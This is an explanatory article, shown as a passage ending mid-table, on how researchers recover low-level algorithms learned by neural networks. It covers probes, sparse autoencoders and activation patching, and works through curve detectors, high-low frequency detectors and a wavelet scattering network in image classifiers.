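# Unusual low-level algorithms learned by neural networks and how they are interpreted

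## What a low-level algorithm is and how researchers look for one

An artificial neural network is a computer program made almost entirely of numbers. Its designers decide how many numbers it has and how they combine. An automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the steps that the finished network follows from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps neural algorithms, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them.

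Some of the best-understood neural algorithms carry out very simple tasks, such as finding an edge in an image or adding two numbers. A programmer could do each in a few lines of code, but the networks that researchers have taken apart often do the same job in ways that few programmers would think of. Researchers can record every number in a network at every step of its training and use. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) therefore see complexity, rather than opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory of such systems.

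### The parts of a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network small enough to write out in full, with parameters set by hand so that it adds three digits, such as 1, 2 and 3.

The network first turns each digit into a vector (a list of numbers), which is the digit's embedding. In this case the list has a single entry, the digit itself. A middle layer then computes three values, each a weighted sum of the inputs:

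- The first value uses the weights 1, 1, 0 and comes to 1 + 2 = 3.
- The second uses 1, 1, 1 and comes to 6.
- The third uses 0, 0, 1 and comes to 3.

The output layer multiplies these three values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results to get 6. The network's twelve multipliers are called its weights, and they stay the same for every input. The middle values 3, 6 and 3 are activations. For the input 4, 5, 6 they would be 9, 15 and 6.

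Between layers, a neural network applies a nonlinear function to each value. The simplest is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, each output of a stack of layers would just be a weighted sum of the inputs. Two ReLU units are enough to test whether a whole number *s* has reached 10, because ReLU(*s* − 9) − ReLU(*s* − 10) is 0 when *s* is 9 or less and 1 when *s* is 10 or more.

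Most current language models are transformers, which take in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and process each at its own position. At every position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

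$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Each component only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the original embedding plus the components' contributions, which a researcher can examine one by one.

Suppose a transformer reads the digits 1, 2, 3 and has to produce their sum at the last position. The residual stream there starts with information about the 3 alone, so an attention head has to bring in the rest. At each position, the head computes a short query vector, key vector and value vector. It compares the query at the last position with the key at every position so far, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values according to those shares. If each digit gets a share of one third and the values are the digits themselves, the average is 2. An output weight of 3 turns that into 6, which the head adds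 to the residual stream.

The MLP works on each position separately. It takes weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and adds weighted sums of the results back to the stream. Its intermediate values are called neurons. An MLP can compute things that a plain weighted sum can't, such as the two-unit test for "ten or more".

A neuron often has no single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore more often speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A feature is often represented as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations, such as twice the first plus the third. In the residual stream, there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with one entry of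 the vector, because no operation singles out individual entries. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful. Barez and colleagues also count curves and surfaces in activation space as features.

A circuit is a set of features or components, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, but researchers dispute how well it describes large language models.

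### Low-level, and unusual

An algorithm is "low-level" if it works close to the raw input, as edge detection does in an image network, or if it performs an elementary operation, such as addition or finding the larger of two numbers, anywhere in the network. A large language model may not finish adding two numbers until its middle layers, but the addition is still low-level in the second sense.

An algorithm is unusual here if it differs from what a programmer or a school pupil would do. A pupil who adds 1, 2 and 3 will probably get 3 first and then 6, while the hand-built network computes the whole sum in one step, which is a mild difference. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) differed much more. Sharkey and colleagues recall that it had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in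 retrospect. Unusual algorithms can also be simple and elegant, which is how Olah and colleagues came to describe a family of neurons that had at first confused them. These neurons compare fine texture on one side with coarse texture on the other.

The pupil and the hand-built network give the same answers on all 1,000 possible inputs, so comparing those answers cannot show that the two use different methods.

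### Two mathematical tools

The discrete Fourier transform splits a sequence of numbers into regular waves. Suppose the sequence is 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, with entries numbered *n* = 0 to 7. For each whole number *k* from 0 to 4, the transform multiplies every entry by cos(2π*kn*/8), a wave that goes through *k* cycles in eight steps, and adds up the eight products. It then does the same with the sine. The sum of the squares of the two totals is the power at frequency *k*.

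| Cycles in 8 steps (*k*) | Period | Cosine total | Sine total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (constant) | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 16 |

At *k* = 1, the four 1s in the sequence are multiplied by the cosine values 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, and the products sum to zero. At *k* = 4, each 1 is multiplied by −1, so the total is −4. The constant term reflects only the entries' average, which is one half. All the remaining variation has period 2, and the formula ½ − ½cos(π*n*) reproduces all eight entries.

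To apply this to a network, a researcher lists the embeddings of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and follows one entry of the vector as the number increases. If the power of the resulting sequence is concentrated at a few periods, the network is representing numbers by waves, or Fourier features. These waves can carry ordinary information. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 encodes whether each number is odd, so a network that represents numbers with a period-2 wave represents their parity.

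Researchers use principal component analysis to visualize points in a thousand-dimensional space, which they can't plot directly. The method finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. If ten activation vectors lie on a circle in that space, a plot along the first two directions will show the circle, provided nothing else varies more.

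### Evidence from looking

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the kind of question they can answer. Some methods find correlations, while others change something inside the network and observe the effect. Only the second kind supports a claim about cause.

Researchers can start by reading the weights, since this needs no inputs. In a very small network, the weights can be enough to identify the algorithm. For example, if the output weights are 0, 1, 0, the first and third middle values do nothing. Olah and colleagues read parts of InceptionV1 in a similar way and checked their reading by setting weights by hand to reproduce the behaviour, but many smaller weights remained unexplained. Weights are much harder to read when neurons have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five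 meanings feeds another with five, one weight stands for 25 different connections.

A linear probe tests a guess about what the network represents. The researcher collects activations *h* for many inputs, along with the true value of some quantity, and fits a weighted sum *Wh* + *b* to predict that quantity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers in 2017 to study intermediate layers. If the probe does well on new inputs, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations. The information may still be there in some nonlinear form if the probe fails. Since a flexible enough probe can fit almost anything, careful researchers also train it on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

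A good probe still doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, and Geiger and colleagues built their adder to demonstrate this. Its first middle value is always the sum of the first two digits, so a probe reads that sum perfectly for every input. But the output layer multiplies the value by zero, so it has no effect on the output. Such unused quantities can be hard to recognise in a trained network, and chance correlations add to the difficulty. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that in a finite sample even a direction the network never uses will correlate slightly with the target, and finds that probes without a penalty on large weights tend to rely on such directions.

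Sparse dictionaries remove the need to guess the quantity in advance. A sparse dictionary is a second model, trained to rewrite each activation vector *h* as *Dz*. The columns of *D* are a long list of directions, usually many more than *h* has entries, and *z* holds the amount of each. The training objective in its standard form is

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a given entry large and give the feature a name. The basic version, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations at one place in the network. A crosscoder covers several layers at once, and a transcoder imitates what an MLP does to its input.

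The features a dictionary recovers depend a good deal on its settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report a test on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of dictionary recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 directions per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. They also report that in several settings the standard interpretability scores were about the same for networks with random weights as for trained ones. A plausible label is therefore rather weak evidence that a feature matters to the computation.

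An attribution graph joins dictionary features into a proposed circuit for one particular prompt. In the method that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, transcoders replace the MLPs, and the attention shares stay fixed at the values they had on that prompt. One feature's influence on another can then be calculated by multiplication. If a feature has activation 2 and writes with strength 0.5 along the direction a second feature reads from, it contributes 1 to the second feature. Barez and colleagues explain that the transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the graph may miss part of the real mechanism, and that the full graph is too big to read without pruning. The graph is best treated as a detailed hypothesis, to be tested by intervening on the original network.

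### Evidence from interfering

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher sets a component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and sees what the network can no longer do. Researchers can also ablate a single direction *w* by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it, (*h·w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with directions that probes had found. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy at detecting a property need not match how much that property matters to the task.

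Ablation removes everything a component carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The activations hold the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and zeroing them could spoil the answer by removing any of these. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and inserts it into the run on the Colosseum prompt. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark and the model uses it.

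Patching the hand-built adder reveals what the probe missed. The input 1, 2, 3 gives 6. If the network added the first two digits and then used that partial sum, replacing it with the partial sum from 4, 5, 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But when the patch changes the first middle value from 3 to 9, the output stays at 6. Patching the second middle value instead gives 15, the complete sum of the other input. Geiger and colleagues accept an account only if its predictions match the results for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs. In larger networks, researchers can test only a sample of pairs.

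The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". In a run on "Nobel Peace", replacing the activations of the head, the neuron or either word's embedding with those from a run on random words breaks the answer, so all of these are necessary. In the opposite experiment, which inserts activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into the run on random words, patching the neuron alone is sufficient to restore the answer. The neuron's activation already reflects the earlier steps, so running only this experiment would miss most of the circuit.

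Patching and ablation can both mislead. Some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, which makes the original component look much less important than it is. A patch can also change the answer through a path the model doesn't ordinarily use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction mixes two parts. One tracks the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally dormant. The patch carries the signal from the first part into the second. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant paths among the assumptions that patching studies rely on and should state. Zhang and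 Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way the input is corrupted could change which components appear to matter.

### Three questions for every case

Researchers explaining a neural algorithm should establish what the network represents, how it uses that representation, and how much of the behaviour their explanation covers. Probes, dictionary learning and Fourier transforms mostly help identify the representation. To find out how the network uses it, researchers need to examine the weights or intervene on the network, preferably both. To test how much the explanation covers, they can replace all activations outside the proposed circuit with those from a corrupted run and measure how much of the performance remains.

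The hand-built adder can be explained completely. It represents the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the last digit, but it passes on only the sum of all three, and this accounts for its output on every input. Explanations of trained networks are seldom this complete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

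## Edges, curves and frequency boundaries in the early layers of image networks

A network receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. It lays each filter over every patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, which gives a new grid of activations. First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display a filter as a small picture and see which patches would activate it.

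In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show Gabor filters, which look like a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described it as widely accepted that these filters appear in the first layer. Neuroscientists had long known of similar patterns in the visual cortex of animals.

### A wave under a bell curve

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell curve. At horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y*, measured from the filter's centre, the weight is

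$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right),$$

where *x′* = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y′* = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ are the same coordinates turned through an angle θ. The exponential is the bell curve, with width σ, and γ sets how far it stretches along the stripes. The cosine is the wave. Its wavelength λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next, θ is the direction in which it runs, and ψ shifts the stripes relative to the centre.

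With θ = 0, ψ = −90°, a wavelength of six pixels and a σ of about 1.5, the five weights along the middle row are proportional to −1, −2, 0, 2, 1. They respond to a row of pixels as follows.

| Pixels under the filter | What they show | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | even grey | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | dark on the left, light on the right | 30 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | the same edge, one pixel further right | 10 |
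| 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | light on the left, dark on the right | −30 |

A ReLU turns the −30 into zero, so detecting edges of the opposite contrast requires another filter. A horizontal edge produces no response because each row of pixels under the filter is uniform, so its weighted sum is zero. With ψ = 0, the stripes are symmetrical about the centre, and the filter responds to a thin line there instead of an edge.

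The same pattern of weights can detect changes of colour. Suppose the weights on red are −1, −2, 0, 2, 1 and the weights on green are the reverse, 1, 2, 0, −2, −1. An edge between dark and light grey changes red and green together, so their contributions cancel. A patch with green on the left and red on the right gives 60, half from each colour. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many units in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Moving the hue halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the unit by 180 degrees, since both swap the two sides. Many of the network's first-layer filters differ only in rotation, scale and hue.

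### Why the same filters keep appearing

Part of the explanation lies in photographs themselves. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model that had no labels and nothing to classify. It described each small patch *I* of a natural image as a sum of patterns φ*ᵢ* in amounts *aᵢ*, and training adjusted the patterns to make

$$\Big\lVert I-\sum_i a_i\varphi_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

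as small as possible. The penalty *S* is low when most of the amounts are close to zero. Sparse dictionaries for neural networks have an objective of the same form, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trace them back to this model. It recovered patterns like those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes): small, oriented and confined to one part of the patch.

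The penalty favours edges because photographs are mostly smooth areas separated by outlines. A model can describe a patch containing one outline with a few short edges, but would need many single pixels or many waves spanning the patch. Principal component analysis, which has no such penalty, produces waves that fill the whole patch when applied to the same kind of patches.

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reached a similar result in 1997 with independent component analysis, which searches for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. On natural scenes, it also produced small edge filters. The two methods are closely related mathematically, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. Hyvärinen and Hoyer extended the idea in 2000 by grouping filters into small sets. According to Fel and colleagues, these groups behaved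 like the cortex's complex cells, which respond to an edge of the right orientation regardless of its exact position.

These results explain why edges are an economical description of photographs. A classifier has a different job, though. Training rewards it for naming dogs and cars, and it never has to reconstruct a patch. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues proposed an explanation for trained networks in *Science* in 2024, based on a quantity called the average gradient outer product. For each training input *x*, a researcher computes the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), a list of how much the network's output *f* changes when each input value changes slightly. Multiplying every entry of the list by every other gives a square table, and averaging the tables over *n* inputs gives

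$$M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_j)\,\nabla f(x_j)^{\top}.$$

The proposal is that in a trained network the first layer's weights *W* satisfy *W*ᵀ*W* ∝ *M*, or a fixed power of *M*, and that later layers obey the same rule with gradients taken at their own inputs. Suppose a network sees three pixels and its output is ½(*x*₁ − *x*₂)². The gradient is (*x*₁ − *x*₂) times (1, −1, 0), so *M* is a multiple of

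$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If *W*ᵀ*W* has this form, every first-layer filter must be a multiple of (1, −1, 0), which is the simplest possible edge detector.

In a 2023 study of convolutional networks, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed the average over image patches and found that it correlated strongly with the filters of several well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then applied the rule to a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images and doesn't learn layers of weights by gradient descent. Repeatedly updating its similarity measure with *M* also produced edge detectors. This is better evidence than the correlation in finished networks, which could have many causes.

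The rule does not fully explain Gabor filters. A rotation that mixes the filters leaves *W*ᵀ*W* unchanged, so *M* determines which combinations of pixels the layer responds to, and how strongly, but not the individual filters. The gradients also depend on the trained weights. The rule therefore describes how a layer adapts to whatever its network's output is sensitive to, while the statistics of photographs remain the best explanation of why the output is sensitive to short edges.

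### From lines to curves

InceptionV1 is a 2014 network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers at OpenAI analyzed its early layers in detail in 2020 and 2021, and later work has revised parts of their account. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found neurons that respond to curves in four successive layers and focused on ten in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to arcs at one orientation, with a typical radius of about 60 pixels.

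An arc is a chain of short lines whose direction changes steadily. In an arc shaped like the top of a circle, the line rises at the left end, runs level in the middle and falls at the right end. To detect it, a neuron needs positive weights from detectors of rising lines on the left, level lines in the middle and falling lines on the right. A bowl-shaped arc has the same directions in the opposite order, and negative weights on that arrangement keep the neuron from responding to it.

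InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. The third convolutional layer contains small detectors that respond to several concentric arcs at once. The next layer, mixed3a, has larger curve detectors, and mixed3b combines those with line detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed the five-by-five block of weights that connects a mixed3a curve detector to a mixed3b detector of the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, so the earlier neuron excites the later one when it detects a small curve tangent to the larger curve at any point along the arc. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. If the two detectors' orientations differ slightly, the weights are often larger on the side of the arc where they align better.

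Curve detectors in the two earlier layers also respond weakly to arcs rotated by 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, as we would expect if the negative weights cancel them.

The curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, which a programmer would probably not have planned. This "combing" might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or it might be a by-product of a shortcut in the wiring. Cammarata and colleagues list several explanations without favouring any. Combing also occurs in other networks, and there is weak evidence of it in the brain. When another team searched for the image that most excited a neuron in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the best results was a circle with lines sticking outwards.

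The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are their incoming weights. If the positive weights into one detector form an arc that opens downwards, the weights into the detector a quarter turn away form the same arc turned by 90 degrees. Rotating the image around a point therefore has much the same effect as passing the activations along from each neuron to the next. The technical name for this is equivariance. Writing *T* for a rotation applied to two neurons *a* and *b*, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* puts it as

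$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

which holds approximately in InceptionV1. The weight between two curve detectors depends on how far apart their orientations are, whatever those orientations happen to be.

Some network designs impose this rule from the start. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet, requiring half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but it learned recognisable counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. So the rotated families don't seem to be peculiar to one set of weights.

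In 2020 this was an observation without much theory behind it. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for it by proving that if a network as a whole respects a symmetry, each of its layers must too. The proof requires the network's parameters to be identifiable, which roughly means that its behaviour determines its weights up to trivial changes such as renumbering the neurons. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for a large class of networks and conjecture it for others. The result fits InceptionV1 only loosely, because photographs have a right way up and a good classifier need not treat every rotation alike.

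### Testing the curve detectors

Many of the smaller weights in the curve circuit have no known role, so examining the large ones isn't enough to establish what the neurons do. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew thousands of artificial curves with different orientations and radii. The curves that excited the neurons most produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference.

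A neuron could pass this test by responding to any shape with a line in the right direction. To rule that out, the team drew angles and rounded them off step by step. The angles excited the neurons, mainly when one side matched the direction of the curve, but the peak response rose with every step towards a smooth arc.

Rotating photographs that strongly excited one detector showed how the family of curve detectors works together. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its response against the angle, was bell-shaped, and as one neuron's response faded the next one's grew. Tests with artificial curves revealed two large gaps between the bells, and some smaller ones, where no detector in the family responded strongly. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

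The results were less clear for ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and unrelated images. Nearly all the patches that strongly activated neuron 379 contained curves. But the neuron was active on only 11% of patches, usually weakly, and many of the patches that activated it weakly didn't look like curves. When the team weighted each patch by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and pictures of what had activated the neuron did show faint curves in many patches labelled as unrelated. These results support calling the neuron a curve detector when it fires strongly, but it is less certain that the name fits its weak activity.

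In tests with artificial curves, changes in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice could shift an activation by several standard deviations. The algorithm recognises curves in a great variety of photographs, but its response varies much less smoothly than a geometrical formula's would.

In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations, which shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The match is only approximate, so the unexplained weights may also play a role.

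### Missing curves and a rippled circle

The gaps between the orientations of the known curve neurons are odd, since curves in photographs come in every orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders, the basic type of sparse dictionary. The dictionary for mixed3b had eight features for every neuron it described. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to artificial curves at orientations in the gaps. The network represented those curves with combinations of neurons, so searching one neuron at a time had missed them.

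Gorton also examined one of the neurons that respond to two orientations, which Olah and colleagues had suspected was a case of superposition. The dictionary split the neuron mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves, and a third that responded to both. Dictionaries with a stronger penalty on active features gave less weight to the third feature and more to the other two, which suggests that the third was a fault of the method. This evidence is not conclusive, because a stronger penalty encourages separation in any case. Gorton presented the work as a very early report based on examples. The dictionaries covered only one of several parallel branches in mixed3b, and a follow-up in the same paper found that even the most concentrated feature had about a fifth of its positive weight on other branches.

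In separate work Gorton described the shape that the whole family makes in activation space. Imagine rotating an arc through 360 degrees and recording the activations of all the curve detectors at each step. Each recording is a point in a space with one dimension per detector, and after a full turn the points return to where they started, so they trace a closed loop. If every detector had a very broad tuning curve, shaped like a single cosine wave, the loop would be a flat circle. The real detectors have narrow tuning curves, so the loop has to bend into further dimensions as one detector hands over to the next. Seen from most angles it looks like a circle with ripples. (The curves along which a language model counts characters ripple in a similar way.)

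In 2026, Fel and colleagues measured the ripples using a dictionary whose entries are blocks of several directions instead of single directions. A block switches on or off as a whole, and while it is on, the activation can vary freely across its directions. One block of up to 16 dimensions captured the entire curve family. They rotated artificial curves and split the block's output into Fourier components, which are waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. The first three components carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together, and each of the others carried much less.

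These figures show what the extra waves contribute. If the wave that repeats ω times per turn has a share *p*ω of the variance and traces a true circle in its own plane, the similarity between the representations of two curves whose orientations differ by an angle δ is

$$\sum_\omega p_\omega\cos(\omega\delta).$$

A similarity of 1 means the two representations are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On a flat circle, curves 60 degrees apart have a similarity of cos 60° = 0.5. With the three measured waves, rescaled so their shares add up to one, the similarity drops to about 0.1. The ripples thus make it easier for a later layer to tell neighbouring orientations apart with a weighted sum.

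The second wave repeats every 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some families of units respond the same way to a pattern and its upside-down version. It would also explain the echoes in the earlier layers. They compare the block to the way V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, encode orientation. Area V4 encodes a boundary's curvature and its position on the object, and they predict that deeper layers will contain a richer code of that kind.

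On this account, the ten neurons described in 2020 and the additional features found in 2024 are pieces of one continuous representation, and the number of pieces depends partly on the method used to find them. Any closed loop can be written as a sum of such waves, so their presence alone proves little. It is more informative that three of them account for so much, because Fel and colleagues report that randomly chosen comparisons don't show the same concentration. The measurements describe the activations but don't test whether later layers use the loop as a single unit or respond to separate stretches of it.

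### Where fine texture meets a smooth background

Curve detectors are fairly easy to predict, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family its authors would not have expected. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond to image patches with a high-frequency pattern, such as fine texture, on one side and a low-frequency pattern, such as a smooth or blurred area, on the other. The neurons respond to different orientations of the dividing line, and together they cover the full circle.

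These neurons probably help the network find the outlines of objects. When a camera focuses on a hummingbird, it records the tiny feathers on the bird's head sharply and blurs the leaves behind it. The change in detail marks the bird's outline even where the bird and the leaves have the same brightness and colour. The neurons also respond to features other than object outlines, such as the border between a music player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

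The weights show that the network builds these detectors from earlier units that respond to texture in general, weighting them differently on the two sides, rather than from units that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. All the detectors draw on the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one responding to fine patterns and one to coarse patterns. Only the spatial arrangement of the weights changes from detector to detector.

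The researchers confirmed the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks a table of weights into a few recurring patterns. They also tested the two groups with artificial textures of a single frequency. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and both largely ignored the texture's orientation.

A detector for fine texture on the left can be written, in simplified form, as

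$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[(H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}})+(L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{left}})\big],$$

where *H* is the response of the fine-pattern group and *L* that of the coarse-pattern group. Fine texture on the left and a smooth area on the right might give *H* = 1, *L* = 0 on the left and *H* = 0, *L* = 1 on the right, for a total of 2. If the whole patch is finely textured, or the whole patch is smooth, the terms cancel and the result is zero. Swapping the sides gives −2, which the ReLU removes.

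The next layer uses these neurons mostly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect some kind of boundary. These eight typically give similar weights to two detectors that face in opposite directions, since either side of a boundary can be in focus. They also use edges and colour contrasts. Some weights are negative, so that a change of texture counts as evidence against a continuous object at that spot.

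The same kind of family appears in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through their layers. A version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places also has candidates for some directions. The family is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training. The evidence for how it works comes from the weights and from artificial images, and the two agree. One unit in the preceding layer doesn't fit the simple scheme, because it already responds to contrasts of texture, yet the network appears to use it as just another detector of fine patterns.

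Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be extremely strong evidence for universal visual features if an artificial network predicted one that biologists then found. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. In March 2026, AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* reported brain cells close to these detectors, with receptive fields whose two parts respond to different spatial frequencies. Andreas Tolias of Stanford University, one of the discoverers, explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* that classic cells respond to edges in brightness, while these respond to "differences in texture or spatial frequency", the signals needed to separate an object from its background.

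The biological neurons and InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors appear to detect the same cue, a change of spatial frequency, in somewhat different ways. Both halves of an InceptionV1 detector respond to texture in general. One part of the biological receptive field does too, but the other requires a precisely arranged pattern, such as the mouth and nose of a face.

### A texture algorithm written into the weights

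Researchers had to recover InceptionV1's algorithms after training. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a known algorithm into a network's weights, trained the network further and measured how much of the algorithm was left. The task was to classify images by texture or material in four collections, one of them of satellite images.

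The algorithm is the wavelet scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012. It uses Morlet wavelets, which are Gabor filters with a small correction that makes their weights add up to zero. Each wavelet comes as a pair, one with cosine stripes and one with sine stripes. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Apply wavelets of several orientations and sizes to the image.
2. At each point, square the outputs of each pair, add them and take the square root. The result shows how much of that pattern is present and ignores exactly where its stripes fall.
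3. Apply larger wavelets to the result, and combine each pair in the same way.
4. Average over a large area.

For an image *x*, two successive wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂ and an averaging filter φ, this gives

$$S(x)=\big|\,|x*\psi_1|*\psi_2\,\big|*\varphi,$$

where ∗ means applying a filter at every position and the vertical bars stand for combining a pair. The algorithm also keeps the averages after fewer wavelets.

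The algorithm removes the signs because positive and negative responses to a fine texture would otherwise nearly cancel when averaged. For example, in the row of pixels 1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the left half has a fine texture and the right half is smooth. A simple filter that subtracts each pixel from the next gives −2, 2, −2, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average is close to zero. Without the signs, the values are 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average is 1. A second filter can then find where the 2s change to 0s. The second round of wavelets therefore responds to changes in the amount of texture, which is close to what InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors compute. The first round resembles a classical model of V1 that Fel and colleagues also cite, in which a cell sums the squared outputs of filters with the same orientation but different stripe positions.

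Zhang and colleagues' network initially carries out this algorithm exactly. Further training can change every filter and mix channels that the algorithm keeps separate. An optional penalty increases as the weights move away from their starting values. The networks reached the following accuracies on new images from DTD, a collection of 5,640 texture images in 47 classes.

| Network | Trained on 10% of the training images | Trained on all of them |
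|---|---|---|
| Same design, random starting weights | 11.1% | 34.1% |
| Scattering algorithm, filters fixed | 17.2% | 35.4% |
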